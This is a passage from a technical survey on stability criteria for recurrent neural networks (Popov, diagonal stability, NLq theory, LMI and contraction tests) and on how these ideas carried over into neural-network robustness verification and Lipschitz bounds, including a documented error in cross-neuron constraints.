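The ring also shows that a unique equilibrium need not be stable. For slopes in [0, 1], the equilibrium is unique if every principal minor of I − W is positive. A principal minor is the determinant of a submatrix formed from rows and columns with the same numbers. Diagonal stability implies this property, but the converse is false. The ring's principal minors are 1, 1 and 1 + a³, which are positive for every a > 0. With a = 3 and tanh activations, the origin is therefore the only equilibrium, but it is unstable and the network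 oscillates.

### The diagonal condition as Popov's criterion

Forti and Tesi's condition contains no frequency, but Steil and Ritter derived it from Popov's criterion for several nonlinearities. That criterion asks for diagonal matrices T and Λ such that

TK⁻¹ + (T + jωΛ)G(jω)

has a positive definite Hermitian part at every ω. For the Hopfield network, G(jω) = −W/(1 + jω). Choosing T = Λ = D turns the multiplier into D(1 + jω), which cancels the denominator and leaves

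D(K⁻¹ − W).

This matrix has a positive definite Hermitian part exactly when W − K⁻¹ is diagonally stable, which for K = I means that W − I is diagonally stable. Steil and Ritter do the calculation for neurons with different leak rates, where Λ contains the inverse of each rate. They also recover the norm test by setting T = I, Λ = 0 and K = I. The matrix is then I − W/(1 + jω), and its Hermitian part is positive definite if ‖W‖ < 1.

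No other choice of T and Λ extends the criterion to more networks. At ω = 0 the term with Λ vanishes and the condition requires T(K⁻¹ − W) to have a positive definite Hermitian part, which makes W − K⁻¹ diagonally stable with D = T. Popov's criterion and the diagonal condition are therefore equivalent for these networks. Steil and Ritter suspected that the condition might be the best possible for fixed activations known only to lie in the sector [0, 1]. They expected improvements from using further properties of the activations, such as boundedness, slope limits and the sign of the second derivative.

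They also remark that Forti and Tesi's Lyapunov function is not one that their LMI can produce. That seems to be a mistake, at least for fixed weights. Put P = pI and T = Λ = D into the LMI for several nonlinearities, with K = I. It becomes

```
[ −2pI      pW                      ]
[ pWᵀ       D(W − I) + (W − I)ᵀD    ]  <  0,
```

which holds for every sufficiently small p > 0 if W − I is diagonally stable. The corresponding V is p|z|² + 2Σᵢ dᵢ∫hᵢ. Dividing it by 2p gives Forti and Tesi's function with c = 1/p.

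Steil and Ritter used the frequency form to handle weights that change while the network learns, a case that Forti and Tesi's condition handles poorly. They write a weight that varies between α and β as the constant α plus a time-varying gain between 0 and β − α, and treat this gain as one more nonlinearity in the loop. The gain's entry in Λ must be zero because the gain changes with time, but the activations keep their entries.

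Earlier methods checked every combination of the weights' extreme values. For ten neurons with all 100 weights varying, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such matrices, or about 10³⁰, but the linear matrix inequality (LMI) for the same network has 175 unknowns. Steil and Ritter can also use the solver to widen the permitted weight ranges, after a change of variables that keeps the problem linear.

### Unequal leak rates and an open conjecture

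Neuroscientists often prefer a firing-rate network, in which the activation acts on a neuron's total input:

x' = −Lx + g(Wx + u),

where L is a diagonal matrix of positive leak rates. If L = I, the total input y = Wx + u obeys

y' = −y + Wg(y) + u,

which is the Hopfield equation. Forti and Tesi's theorem then shows that y settles, and x follows it.

With unequal leak rates, the substitution produces the term −WLx, which equals −LWx only if W and L commute. Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Competition, Stability, and Functionality in Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Circuits*, proved global stability in the commuting case, for slopes in [0, 1] and diagonally stable W − L. The commuting assumption is severe because it requires wᵢⱼ = 0 whenever neurons i and j have different leak rates, which splits the network into separate parts, each with a single leak rate. The theorem therefore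 does not cover a circuit whose excitatory neurons leak at one rate and whose inhibitory neurons leak at another.

Betteti and colleagues conjectured in December 2025 that diagonal stability of W − L is enough without this assumption. The conjecture is true for two neurons with bounded activations. Diagonal stability requires each self-connection wᵢᵢ to be smaller than its neuron's leak rate, so the dynamics shrink every area in the plane. This rules out periodic oscillations, and since the equilibrium is unique, every trajectory converges to it.

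The evidence for three, four and five neurons is numerical. Betteti and colleagues ran 27,000 simulations with random weights, leak rates, inputs and starting states, using ReLU, saturation, sigmoid and log-sum-exp activations, and every run converged. This suggests that failures are rare among networks drawn this way, but each run followed only one trajectory and could have missed a hidden oscillation like those in the counterexamples to Kalman's conjecture.

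Retnaraj, Betteti and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Limits of Linear-Threshold Networks*, describe the conjecture as long-standing, dating it to Forti and Tesi's paper of 1995. They study activations that rise with slope 1 from 0 to 1 and are constant outside that range, written [·]₀¹, and embed the network in a family with a parameter τ > 0:

x' = (1/τ)(−Lx + [Lx + τ((W − L)x + u)]₀¹).

Setting τ = 1 gives the original network. All members of the family have the same equilibrium, and if one satisfies the diagonal condition, they all do. As τ tends to zero, the network approaches the linear system x' = (W − L)x + u, except that a trajectory reaching the boundary of the permitted states slides along it. As τ grows, each neuron behaves increasingly like an on-off switch.

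Retnaraj and colleagues proved global stability in both the fast and slow limits. In the fast limit, where τ is small, V = Σᵢ dᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ*)² is a Lyapunov function. The boundary acts on each neuron separately and cancels only motion that would take its state out of range, and therefore away from xᵢ*. If V contains no products of different neurons' states, cancelling this motion cannot slow the fall of V, which is why D has to be diagonal. The slow limit needs a different Lyapunov function. As of April 2026, they had no proof for intermediate values of τ, which include the original network's value.

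## Matrix-inequality tests for discrete-time and multilayer recurrent networks

The discrete-time version of the Hopfield network is

x(i+1) = Wg(x(i)) + u,

and it is harder to stabilise than the continuous-time one. For activations with slopes in [0, 1], a single neuron is absolutely stable in continuous time for every w < 1, but in discrete time only for −1 < w < 1. With w = −5 and g(x) = x, each step multiplies the state by −5. In continuous time the same feedback acts gradually and fades as the state approaches zero.

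Trained networks also often have several layers of neurons between one state and the next. The Leuven engineers Johan Suykens, Joos Vandewalle and Bart De Moor developed NLq theory for such networks between 1995 and 1997.

### Networks in NLq form

Suykens and Vandewalle (1995), in *Global asymptotic stability criteria for multilayer recurrent neural networks*, define an NLq system as an alternating sequence of linear maps and sector-bounded nonlinearities, with q layers. For q = 2 and no inputs, the network is

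x(i+1) = g(W₁g(W₂x(i))).

If g lies in the sector [−1, 1], each neuron's output is its input y times a factor γ = g(y)/y, whose magnitude is at most 1. Collecting the factors of each layer in a diagonal matrix gives

x(i+1) = Γ₁W₁Γ₂W₂x(i).

The matrices Γ₁ and Γ₂ change with the state, but the stability proof requires only that they are diagonal and that no entry exceeds 1 in magnitude.

Many other systems have this form. Suykens and Vandewalle list multilayer Hopfield networks, digital filters that overflow, the Lur'e problem itself, and control loops in which one neural network models the machine and another controls it. In such a loop, a signal passes through the controller's layers and then the model's, so the closed loop has more layers than either network alone.

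### The diagonal-scaling criterion

The two-layer network is globally asymptotically stable if there are positive diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ with

‖D₁W₁D₂⁻¹‖ < 1 and ‖D₂W₂D₁⁻¹‖ < 1.

The proof measures the state by the length of D₁x. Diagonal matrices commute, so D₁ and D₂ can move past Γ₁ and Γ₂:

D₁x(i+1) = Γ₁(D₁W₁D₂⁻¹)Γ₂(D₂W₂D₁⁻¹)D₁x(i).

Γ₁ and Γ₂ cannot lengthen a vector, and each bracket shortens it by at least a fixed factor, so the length of D₁x shrinks geometrically. A network with q layers has q such inequalities, and the last one leads back to D₁.

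With one neuron per layer and weights 4 and 0.2, choosing d₂/d₁ = √20 makes both norms about 0.89. This scaling plays the same role as rescaling the states in continuous time. Any such two-layer network passes the test when the product of its two weights has magnitude below 1. If the activations are linear, this condition is also necessary for stability.

Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1997), in *NLq theory*, list two further types of criterion, one based on diagonal dominance and one on condition numbers. Both follow from the same calculation if full matrices T₁ and T₂ replace D₁ and D₂. A full T does not commute with Γ, so a factor TΓT⁻¹ remains, and this factor can lengthen a vector. Its norm is at most the condition number κ(T) = ‖T‖·‖T⁻¹‖, which gives the sufficient condition

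κ(T₁)κ(T₂)·‖T₁W₁T₂⁻¹‖·‖T₂W₂T₁⁻¹‖ < 1.

A better bound is available if TᵀT is nearly diagonal. If the magnitudes of the off-diagonal entries in each row sum to at most δ times the diagonal entry, for some δ < 1, then √((1 + δ)/(1 − δ)) can replace κ(T).

Both are weaker than diagonal scaling as global tests. The condition-number inequality implies ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖ < 1, which a designer can check without choosing T. A full T is more useful near the origin, where tanh is almost linear, so Γ is close to the identity and TΓT⁻¹ has norm close to 1. There it can prove local convergence for a network that fails the global tests, and a smaller condition number enlarges the region of guaranteed convergence.

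### Training under a stability constraint

Engineers in the 1990s often fitted recurrent networks to measured data with dynamic backpropagation, Narendra's procedure for computing how the prediction error over a whole sequence depends on each weight. A small prediction error does not guarantee a stable network, so Suykens and his co-authors minimised the error subject to the NLq inequalities. This adds the scaling matrices as unknowns, but any weights that satisfy the constraint give a provably stable network.

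In their example, the data come from a stable system disturbed by noise. Ordinary training can produce a model that oscillates forever, and the added constraint prevents this. Verreist, Van Acker and colleagues (1997), in *NLq neural control theory*, used constrained training to control a ball rolling on a tilting beam. They fitted a neural model to the system, then used that model to design a linear controller, which they tested on the real apparatus.

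The constraint restricts training to networks that pass a sufficient test for stability, so it also rules out some stable networks that would fit the data better. The alternative at the time was to check stability after training, by simulation or with a separate test. *Stable dynamic backpropagation learning in recurrent neural networks* (1999) proposed two other learning rules that keep the network stable during training, one using multipliers and one limiting the learning rate.

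### A multilayer perceptron inside a Lur'e system

Suykens (1999), in *Lur'e systems with multilayer perceptron and recurrent neural networks*, treats the continuous-time case. The nonlinearity in the loop is now a multilayer perceptron, a feedforward network with one or more hidden layers. With two hidden layers, the loop has the form

x' = Ax + Bw, w = g(W₁v), v = g(W₂x).

It arises when the model and the controller each contain a perceptron with one hidden layer.

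The map from x to w has no sector inequality of the usual kind, because each output depends on all the inputs. The solution is to keep the intermediate signal v and write inequalities for each layer separately. For activations in the sector [0, 1] and any nonnegative diagonal matrices T₁ and T₂,

vᵀT₂(W₂x − v) ≥ 0 and wᵀT₁(W₁v − w) ≥ 0.

Adding both to V' gives a quadratic form in x, v and w, and a matrix inequality ensures that it is negative.

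The earlier conference paper *Absolute stability and dissipativity of continuous time multilayer recurrent neural networks* (Suykens and Vandewalle, 1997) based its condition on a Lur'e–Postnikov function V. Integrals of the inner layer's activations are easy to include in V because their derivatives contain only v and W₂x'. The derivative of an outer activation's integral would contain v', which depends on the slopes of the inner layer's activations, so V' would no longer be quadratic in the signals.

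Both papers also use dissipativity, a property that includes passivity and finite energy gain, to bound the response to external inputs. As for discrete-time networks, they suggest using the matrix inequalities as constraints in dynamic backpropagation.

### From NLq theory to general LMI tests

Barabanov and Prokhorov (2002), in *Stability analysis of discrete-time recurrent neural networks*, analyze networks whose weights are already fixed, for example by training. They rewrite the network's equations in the standard form of absolute stability theory and solve LMIs to determine whether the network is globally exponentially stable. Their method allows nonzero biases (constant inputs), which most trained networks have and earlier treatments did not readily handle. It also recovers several earlier tests as special cases.

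Extending the state shows how a multilayer network can become a single-layer one. For q = 2, store the output h of the hidden layer as part of the state:

h(i+1) = g(W₂x(i)), x(i+1) = g(W₁h(i)).

This network takes two steps for each step of the original and is stable exactly when the original is. Its weight matrix has W₁ and W₂ as off-diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere. Some diagonal scaling brings the norm of this matrix below 1 exactly when the two NLq inequalities hold.

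According to Barabanov and Singh (2015), in *Stability of Discrete Time Recurrent Neural Networks and Nonlinear optimization problems*, the 2002 paper showed that the NLq criterion is weaker than the circle criterion. One reason is that the NLq proof uses only the magnitude of γ, although for tanh and ReLU γ is never negative. The difference matters in the network

x₁(i+1) = x₂(i+1) = 0.9(g₁(x₁(i)) − g₂(x₂(i))).

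After one step both states have the same value s. If g₁ and g₂ lie in the sector [0, 1], then g₁(s) and g₂(s) both lie between 0 and s, so they differ by at most |s|, and |s| shrinks by at least a tenth at every step. The NLq criterion cannot prove this network stable, because it must also cover the wider sector [−1, 1], which includes g₁(x) = x and g₂(x) = −x, and these multiply s by 1.8 at every step. The LMI of the circle criterion does prove stability, with the Lyapunov function V = 5x₁² − 8x₁x₂ + 5x₂². The proof needs the x₁x₂ term, which a diagonal scaling cannot provide.

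Barabanov and Prokhorov also gave a criterion that uses monotonicity, but Barabanov and Singh report that it is only sufficient when there are many nonlinearities, and that it fails for some networks that are stable in practice. Barabanov and Singh study an earlier method that needs no quadratic Lyapunov function. It starts from a set that contains all the states, computes a smaller polytope that must contain them after the next time step, and repeats. If the polytopes shrink to the equilibrium, the network is stable. Each iteration maximises a weighted sum of activations over a polytope, which is difficult because the sum can have several local maxima. Barabanov and Singh prove that, for a wide range of activations, the sum has at most one local maximum on any hyperplane, which makes the search more manageable.

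LMIs nevertheless became the usual tool. In *Stability analysis of discrete-time recurrent neural networks*, Liu (2009) put Hopfield, Cohen–Grossberg and several other kinds of network into one standard form, a linear system connected to a static nonlinearity, and used the S-procedure to derive stability criteria for it.

Nikolakopoulou, Hong and Braatz (2022), in *Dynamic state feedback controller and observer design*, point out that the usual Lur'e form, with y = Cx, describes only networks with one hidden layer. They use

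y = Cx + Eφ(y)

instead, where y contains the inputs of the neurons in every layer and E passes the outputs of each layer on to the next. The sector inequalities then apply to all layers at once, and a quadratic Lyapunov function leads to an LMI for any number of layers. They used LMIs of this kind to design controllers for the acidity in two connected tanks.

### Schur diagonal stability and the two-neuron networks

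For a network with a single layer, the diagonal-scaling criterion requires a positive diagonal matrix D with

WᵀDW < D.

A matrix W with this property is Schur diagonally stable. The proof compares two trajectories with the same input. Let Δx be the difference between their states and Δg the difference between their activations. One time step later, ΔxᵀDΔx becomes ΔgᵀWᵀDWΔg, which is less than ΔgᵀDΔg unless Δg is zero. Since no activation has a slope larger than 1 in magnitude, ΔgᵀDΔg is at most ΔxᵀDΔx. This last inequality requires D to be diagonal, because the slope bound limits each neuron separately.

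D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2023), in *An Incremental Input-to-State Stability Condition for a Class of Recurrent Neural Networks*, generalise this test to networks that also contain linear neurons, for which D may have a full block. They prove that, under their condition, trajectories with the same inputs converge to each other from any starting states, and small differences between inputs have small effects. An older condition replaces every weight by its absolute value. The matrix with rows (0.4178, −0.8544) and (0.8199, 0.3573) fails that condition because its matrix of absolute values has an eigenvalue of 1.225. The original matrix is close to a scaled rotation. It shrinks every vector and passes the diagonal test even with D = I.

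Now take the two-neuron network from the continuous-time analysis, with cross-weights a and b:

x₁(i+1) = a·g₁(x₂(i)), x₂(i+1) = b·g₂(x₁(i)).

WᵀDW is diagonal, with entries b²d₂ and a²d₁. The test therefore requires

b²d₂ < d₁ and a²d₁ < d₂.

For a = 4 and b = 0.2, the ratio d₂/d₁ must lie between 16 and 25, so the weights d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 20 that worked in continuous time also work here. For a = 10 and b = −10, the test requires both 100d₂ < d₁ and 100d₁ < d₂, which is impossible.

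The second network is unstable in discrete time. With tanh activations, it has a cycle of period four that passes almost exactly through (10, 10), (10, −10), (−10, −10) and (−10, 10). With g(x) = x, the state vector rotates by a quarter-turn and grows tenfold in length at each step.

In continuous time the same weights also rotate the state, but the leak term −x pulls it inwards. The eigenvalues of W are ±10j, so those of the linear continuous-time network are −1 ± 10j. Stability requires only that their real part be negative, and it is −1 however fast the state rotates. In discrete time the eigenvalues of W must have magnitude below 1. For the weights 4 and 0.2 they are about ±0.89, which satisfies both conditions.

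A simulation with time step h connects the two cases. It replaces x by (1 − h)x + hWg(x), which for h = 1 is the discrete-time network. For weights 10 and −10 and g(x) = x, each step multiplies the length of the state by

√((1 − h)² + 100h²),

which is less than 1 only if h < 2/101. The simulation therefore needs a step of less than about two percent of the neurons' time constant to reproduce the stability of the linear circuit.

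A network that passes the discrete-time test always passes the continuous-time one, with the same D. The square of the length of D^(1/2)(x − Wx) cannot be negative, so

2xᵀDWx ≤ xᵀDx + xᵀWᵀDWx < 2xᵀDx

for every nonzero x, and this is the diagonal stability of W − I.

### The contraction conditions of 2026

*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) studies contraction, which requires the distance between any two trajectories to shrink exponentially in one fixed norm. It uses norms of the form √(xᵀPx) and gives LMIs for eight cases: Hopfield and firing-rate networks, in discrete and continuous time, with slopes in [−1, 1] or in [0, 1].

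For the continuous-time Hopfield network with slopes in [0, 1], the difference between two trajectories obeys Δx' = −Δx + WΔg. Contraction at rate c means that ΔxᵀPΔx decays at rate 2c. Adding the slope inequality for each neuron, with the weights in a positive diagonal matrix Q, gives the condition

```
[ −2(1 − c)P     PW + Q ]
[ WᵀP + Q        −2Q    ]  ≤  0.
```

The gain from monotonicity comes from one identity for each neuron:

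2Δg(Δx − Δg) = (Δx² − Δg²) − (Δx − Δg)².

Slopes in [−1, 1] guarantee only that the first bracket on the right is nonnegative, while slopes in [0, 1] make the whole right-hand side nonnegative, a condition stronger by the last square. Every W that passes the test for [−1, 1] therefore also passes the test for [0, 1]. In discrete time, the test for [−1, 1] reduces to Schur diagonal stability, even though it allows a full P. The network with weights 0.9 and −0.9 fails the discrete-time test for [−1, 1] but passes the one for [0, 1].

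For two neurons with cross-weights a and b and no self-connections, the exact limits are as follows.

| Property | a and b of the same sign | a and b of opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction in discrete time | ab < 1 | ab > −1 |
| Contraction in continuous time, slopes in [−1, 1] | ab < 1 | ab > −1 |
| Contraction in continuous time, slopes in [0, 1] | ab < 1 | ab > −4 |
| Convergence to the equilibrium in continuous time, slopes in [0, 1] | ab < 1 | no limit |

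Monotonicity helps only when the two weights have opposite signs. Gokhale et al. show that the weights 4 and −4 give a diagonally stable W − I but no contraction in any norm of this form, and their argument extends to every pair of weights a and b with ab ≤ −4. The continuous-time network with weights 10 and −10 therefore settles from every starting state, although two of its trajectories can temporarily move apart in any such norm.

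In the other direction, contraction implies diagonal stability. The corresponding matrix for the continuous-time firing-rate network x' = −x + g(Wx + u) is

```
[ −2(1 − c)P     P + WᵀQ ]
[ P + QW         −2Q     ]  ≤  0.
```

Adding its four blocks gives

Q(W − I) + (W − I)ᵀQ ≤ −2cP,

so W − I is diagonally stable with D = Q.

W passes the firing-rate test exactly when Wᵀ passes the Hopfield test. Multiplying the firing-rate matrix on both sides by the block-diagonal matrix with blocks P⁻¹ and Q⁻¹ gives the Hopfield matrix with Wᵀ, P⁻¹ and Q⁻¹ in place of W, P and Q. Similar arguments cover the other cases, so each result for one architecture gives a result for the other. If W is symmetric, the two tests coincide. In continuous time with slopes in [0, 1], they are then also exact, because every symmetric W whose largest eigenvalue α is below 1 passes. For positive α, they give the best possible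 rate, 1 − α.

For a general W, an exact check of contraction in a norm of this kind needs one inequality for every combination of slopes 0 and 1, which makes 2ⁿ inequalities for n neurons, or more than a billion for 30. The LMI replaces them with a problem solvable in polynomial time. Gokhale and his co-authors call a network that satisfies the LMI S-contracting, after the S-procedure. With several neurons, the S-procedure gives a sufficient but not always necessary condition, so a network may be contracting without being S-contracting.

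The same inequalities help design controllers. State feedback u = Kx changes the weight matrix of a firing-rate network from W to W + BK, where B contains the input weights, and solving an LMI can give a K that makes the resulting network contracting. If the controller cannot measure the whole state, it needs an observer, a second network that estimates the state from the available measurements. Gokhale and colleagues prove that a contracting observer and a contracting feedback design can be combined into a globally exponentially stable loop, even if the combined loop is not contracting.

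### Weights that satisfy the test by construction

NLq training had to keep an inequality satisfied while the weights changed. D'Amico and colleagues note that a penalty in the training objective can serve the same purpose, and that for some controller designs the condition becomes an LMI. A penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out, so the designer still has to check the trained network.

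Gokhale and colleagues avoid the constraint by writing every admissible weight matrix in terms of free parameters. A firing-rate network passes their continuous-time test for slopes in [0, 1] at rate c exactly when

W = 2√(1 − c)·Q^(−1/2)SP^(1/2) − Q⁻¹P

for some positive definite P, positive diagonal Q and matrix S with ‖S‖ ≤ 1. All three can be computed from unconstrained numbers. For example, S = X(I + XᵀX)^(−1/2) has norm below 1 for every square matrix X. Ordinary gradient training can then adjust these numbers freely, and every network it produces is contracting. For one neuron, with r = √(p/q), the formula becomes

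w = 2√(1 − c)·sr − r², with |s| ≤ 1,

which takes every value up to 1 − c, including strongly negative ones such as −5.

They used this formula to train implicit networks, whose output is the equilibrium of a recurrent network. Contraction guarantees that this equilibrium exists and is unique. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, their model classified 82.3% of the test images correctly with 134,000 parameters. An earlier equilibrium model reached 82.0% with 854,000. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the larger set of allowed weights, because the new model also lets W depend on the input image.

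## What quadratic-constraint verification took from stability theory

Most image classifiers are feedforward networks, in which a signal passes through each layer only once. Such a network has no trajectories, so the question of whether it settles doesn't arise. Neural network verification is instead the task of proving that a network gives an acceptable output for every input in a certain set. For a classifier, the set might contain all images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and an output is then acceptable if the correct class still has the highest score.

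Testing many inputs can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. Computing the exact set of possible outputs is usually too hard, and exact methods such as integer programming can take time exponential in the size of the network. Fazlyab and colleagues developed DeepSDP, which computes a simpler set guaranteed to contain all the outputs. If every point in this larger set is acceptable, so is every output of the network. If some point is unacceptable, the network may or may not produce an unacceptable output.

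### The two proofs side by side

In a network with one hidden layer, the neurons receive y = W₀x + b₀ and produce v = g(y), and the output is f(x) = W₁v + b₁. DeepSDP proves statements of the form s(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in a set X, where s is a quadratic function. Its proof has the same steps as that of the circle criterion.

| Step | Circle criterion | DeepSDP |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | V' < 0 for every nonzero state x | s(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every input x in X |
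| Constraint in place of the nonlinearity | φ(ky − φ) ≥ 0 | vᵢ(yᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0 for each neuron, plus optional extra constraints |
| Constraint in place of the input set | none | for an interval [l, u], (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0 |
| Weights | λ ≥ 0 | one nonnegative weight per constraint |
| LMI | V' plus the weighted constraint is negative for all nonzero (x, φ) | s plus the weighted constraints is at most zero for all (x, v) |
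| Conclusion | the added term is at least zero, so V' < 0 | the added terms are at least zero for x in X, so s ≤ 0 |

A network with two ReLU neurons shows the right-hand column at work. Let v₁ = ReLU(x) and v₂ = ReLU(−x). Their sum is |x|, because one of them equals |x| and the other is zero. Suppose we want to prove that the output is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1. The interval gives the constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0, and the neurons give v₁(x − v₁) ≥ 0 and v₂(−x − v₂) ≥ 0. With weights ½, 1 and 1,

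½(1 − x²) + v₁(x − v₁) + v₂(−x − v₂) + (v₁ + v₂ − 1) = −½(x − v₁ + v₂)² − ½(v₁ + v₂ − 1)².

The right-hand side is never positive. On the left, the first three terms are nonnegative for every x in the interval, so the last term cannot be positive, which means v₁ + v₂ ≤ 1. A solver would find these weights from an LMI for the vector (x, v₁, v₂, 1).

Fazlyab and his co-authors point out that the final 1 in that vector is a small departure from robust control. It supplies the constant terms that a verification proof needs for the biases, the limits of the input set and the output threshold. The inequalities in a stability proof have no constant terms because all signals are measured from the equilibrium.

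The larger change is that verification uses no Lyapunov function. Applying the circle criterion means finding a matrix P for which V decreases at every state, whereas in verification the user supplies s and the main unknowns are the weights. The threshold can also be an unknown. If d replaces 1 in the example, the solver can minimize d, and the smallest value it can certify is exactly 1.

The sector constraints cannot prove that the output of this network is at least 0, because they also allow the function min(0, y), whose slopes are between 0 and 1. Using it in both neurons gives −|x|. DeepSDP therefore adds the constraints v ≥ 0, v ≥ y and v(v − y) = 0, which together describe ReLU exactly. For this network, adding v ≥ 0 is enough to prove the bound. The weight on the equation can have either sign, since v(v − y) is always zero for ReLU.

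The S-procedure can lose information when it combines several constraints, so the test may be inexact even when each neuron is described exactly. Fazlyab and colleagues measured this loss on random ReLU networks with ten inputs by bounding the largest output over a small box of inputs. With one hidden layer, the true maximum averaged 1.07 and the DeepSDP bound averaged 1.12. With two layers, the true maximum averaged 2.04 and the DeepSDP bound 2.52, while a linear programming method that needs less computation gave 7.62. For five layers they report no exact value, but the DeepSDP bound was about 219 and the linear programming bound about 3,004.

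Fazlyab and his co-authors call the S-procedure the crux of their derivation and cite Yakubovich for it. They credit robust control with developing quadratic constraints, citing Megretski and Rantzer, and cite Zames and Falb for the slope bound. Their 47 references include nothing by Lur'e or Popov and nothing on Hopfield networks or NLq systems. The ideas thus seem to have reached verification through robust control rather than through the earlier work on recurrent networks. Twenty years earlier, Suykens had written a separate sector inequality for each layer of a perceptron, but he used these inequalities to prove stability.

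### The Lipschitz constant of |x|

A related question is how much the output can change when the input changes a little. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L for which

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L|a − b| for all inputs a and b.

For a classifier, a bound on the Lipschitz constant L gives a guarantee against small perturbations. If the correct class leads every other class by a margin m, no perturbation shorter than m/(√2·L) can change the predicted class.

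The simplest bound on the Lipschitz constant is the product of the weight matrices' norms. It holds because activations with slopes in [0, 1] never increase the difference between two inputs. In the network for |x|, the weights into the neurons are 1 and −1, and the weights out of them are 1 and 1. Both matrices have norm √2, so the bound is 2, while the true constant is 1.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, obtain better bounds from the slope constraint. For one hidden layer and slopes in [0, 1], their LMI is

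```
[ −L²I      W₀ᵀT           ]
[ TW₀       −2T + W₁ᵀW₁    ]  ≤  0,
```

where T contains the weights of the neurons' slope constraints. With both weights equal to 1 and L = 1, the matrix for |x| is

```
[ −1    1   −1 ]
[  1   −1    1 ]
[ −1    1   −1 ]
```

This equals −ppᵀ for the column vector p = (1, −1, 1), so it has no positive eigenvalue and the LMI holds. Written in terms of the differences between two inputs and their hidden outputs, the certificate is

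(Δv₁ + Δv₂)² − Δx² + 2Δv₁(Δx − Δv₁) + 2Δv₂(−Δx − Δv₂) = −(Δx − Δv₁ + Δv₂)².

The two slope terms are nonnegative, so (Δv₁ + Δv₂)² ≤ Δx². This proves L ≤ 1, and no smaller value is possible because |x| has slope 1 for positive x.

The factor of 2 between the two bounds comes entirely from monotonicity. The product-of-norms bound also holds for activations with slopes in [−1, 1], such as g(y) = |y|. With g(y) = |y|, the same weights give the output 2|x|, which has Lipschitz constant 2. The slope constraint excludes such activations, and the same constraint allowed strongly negative feedback in the tests for recurrent networks.

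### Comparing neurons instead of times

Much of classical absolute stability theory does not apply to feedforward networks. Frequency plots are not useful because the linear part of each layer is a constant matrix, which has the same response at all frequencies. Popov's integral term is part of a Lyapunov function, which decreases along trajectories, and a feedforward network has no trajectories.

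The comparison of values at different times did carry over, in altered form. O'Shea, Zames and Falb used the fact that a fixed nondecreasing function keeps inputs at two moments in the same order. In a feedforward network, one can compare two neurons that apply the same function. If neurons i and j receive yᵢ and yⱼ, the slope bound gives

(vᵢ − vⱼ)((yᵢ − yⱼ) − (vᵢ − vⱼ)) ≥ 0.

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas include this constraint in DeepSDP and draw the analogy themselves, treating the layer number as time and the network as a system that applies the same nonlinearity at each step. Summing the constraints for all pairs of neurons, each multiplied by a nonnegative weight, produces a symmetric doubly hyperdominant matrix whose rows and columns correspond to neurons instead of moments in time.

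A network with two tanh neurons shows the benefit:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

The sector inequalities alone allow v₁ = 0 and v₂ = x − 1, so they give no lower bound on the output that holds for all x. But the inputs of the two neurons always differ by 2, so with D = v₁ − v₂ the pair constraint becomes D(2 − D) ≥ 0. D therefore lies between 0 and 2, and the output lies between −0.5 and 1.5.

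Fazlyab and colleagues found in their experiments that constraints between neurons in different layers considerably improved the bounds for deep networks, while constraints between neurons in the same layer did not noticeably improve them. A network with 1,000 neurons has almost 500,000 pairs of neurons, and the constraints on most of these pairs seem redundant, but there was no known way to tell in advance which ones matter.

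### The error in the cross-neuron weights

The Lipschitz paper used the same pair constraints in its most accurate version, where they are invalid. Pauli, Koch and colleagues found the mistake in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) and demonstrated it with the two-neuron tanh network above, up to changes of sign. Between −π/2 and π/2 this network approximates the cosine, so its Lipschitz constant is close to 1. But the faulty LMI has a solution for every L > 0, which would mean that the output is constant.

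A short calculation shows how this happens. To bound L, we compare two inputs a and b. Let Δyᵢ and Δvᵢ be the changes in the input and output of neuron i when x goes from b to a. The faulty lemma applies the pair inequality to these changes:

(Δv₁ − Δv₂)((Δy₁ − Δy₂) − (Δv₁ − Δv₂)) ≥ 0.

In the example, both neurons' inputs change by a − b, so Δy₁ − Δy₂ = 0. The inequality then becomes −(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² ≥ 0, which holds only if Δv₁ = Δv₂ and hence f(a) = f(b). But f(0) is about 1.02 and f(2) is about −0.27, so the inequality fails for a = 0 and b = 2.

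The mistake is in the recentring. The function that turns Δyᵢ into Δvᵢ is

hᵢ(Δ) = g(yᵢ(b) + Δ) − g(yᵢ(b)).

The recentred function has slopes in [0, 1] for every neuron, but it depends on yᵢ(b), the neuron's starting point. Two neurons with different starting points therefore have different functions h₁ and h₂, even though both apply tanh. The proof in the Lipschitz paper shows that each recentred function satisfies the slope bound, but then uses a lemma that requires them all to be the same function. If the functions differ, T must be diagonal.

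Pauli and her co-authors also give a counterexample to the lemma itself. Let two ReLU neurons have inputs (0, 1) at a and (−1.5, 0) at b. Then Δy = (1.5, 1) and Δv = (0, 1), and the left-hand side of the faulty inequality is −1 · (0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (Their version has an extra factor of 2 and should give −3, although the paper prints −2. The sign is all that matters.)

The error does not affect DeepSDP, which compares two neurons at the same input, where both apply the same function. It also does not affect the versions of the Lipschitz test that use one weight per neuron or one per layer, so the certificate for |x| still holds.

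Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the bounds from the coupled version almost coincided with a simple lower bound, the norm of the product of the weight matrices. They took this as a sign of accuracy, but it was a warning sign. In the counterexample, that product is 0, and the faulty test reproduces this lower bound even though the true Lipschitz constant is close to 1.

Pauli and colleagues state the corrected theorem with diagonal weights only, and later work such as *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses this form. They also used the LMI in training, much as Suykens and his co-authors had used the NLq inequalities. For a fixed T, the LMI can be rearranged to be linear in the network's weights. Their algorithm keeps two copies of the weights, adjusting one to fit the data and the other to satisfy the LMI while bringing the two closer together. The copy that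 satisfies the LMI has the desired Lipschitz bound at every stage of training.

### Neural network controllers and the return of the Lur'e loop

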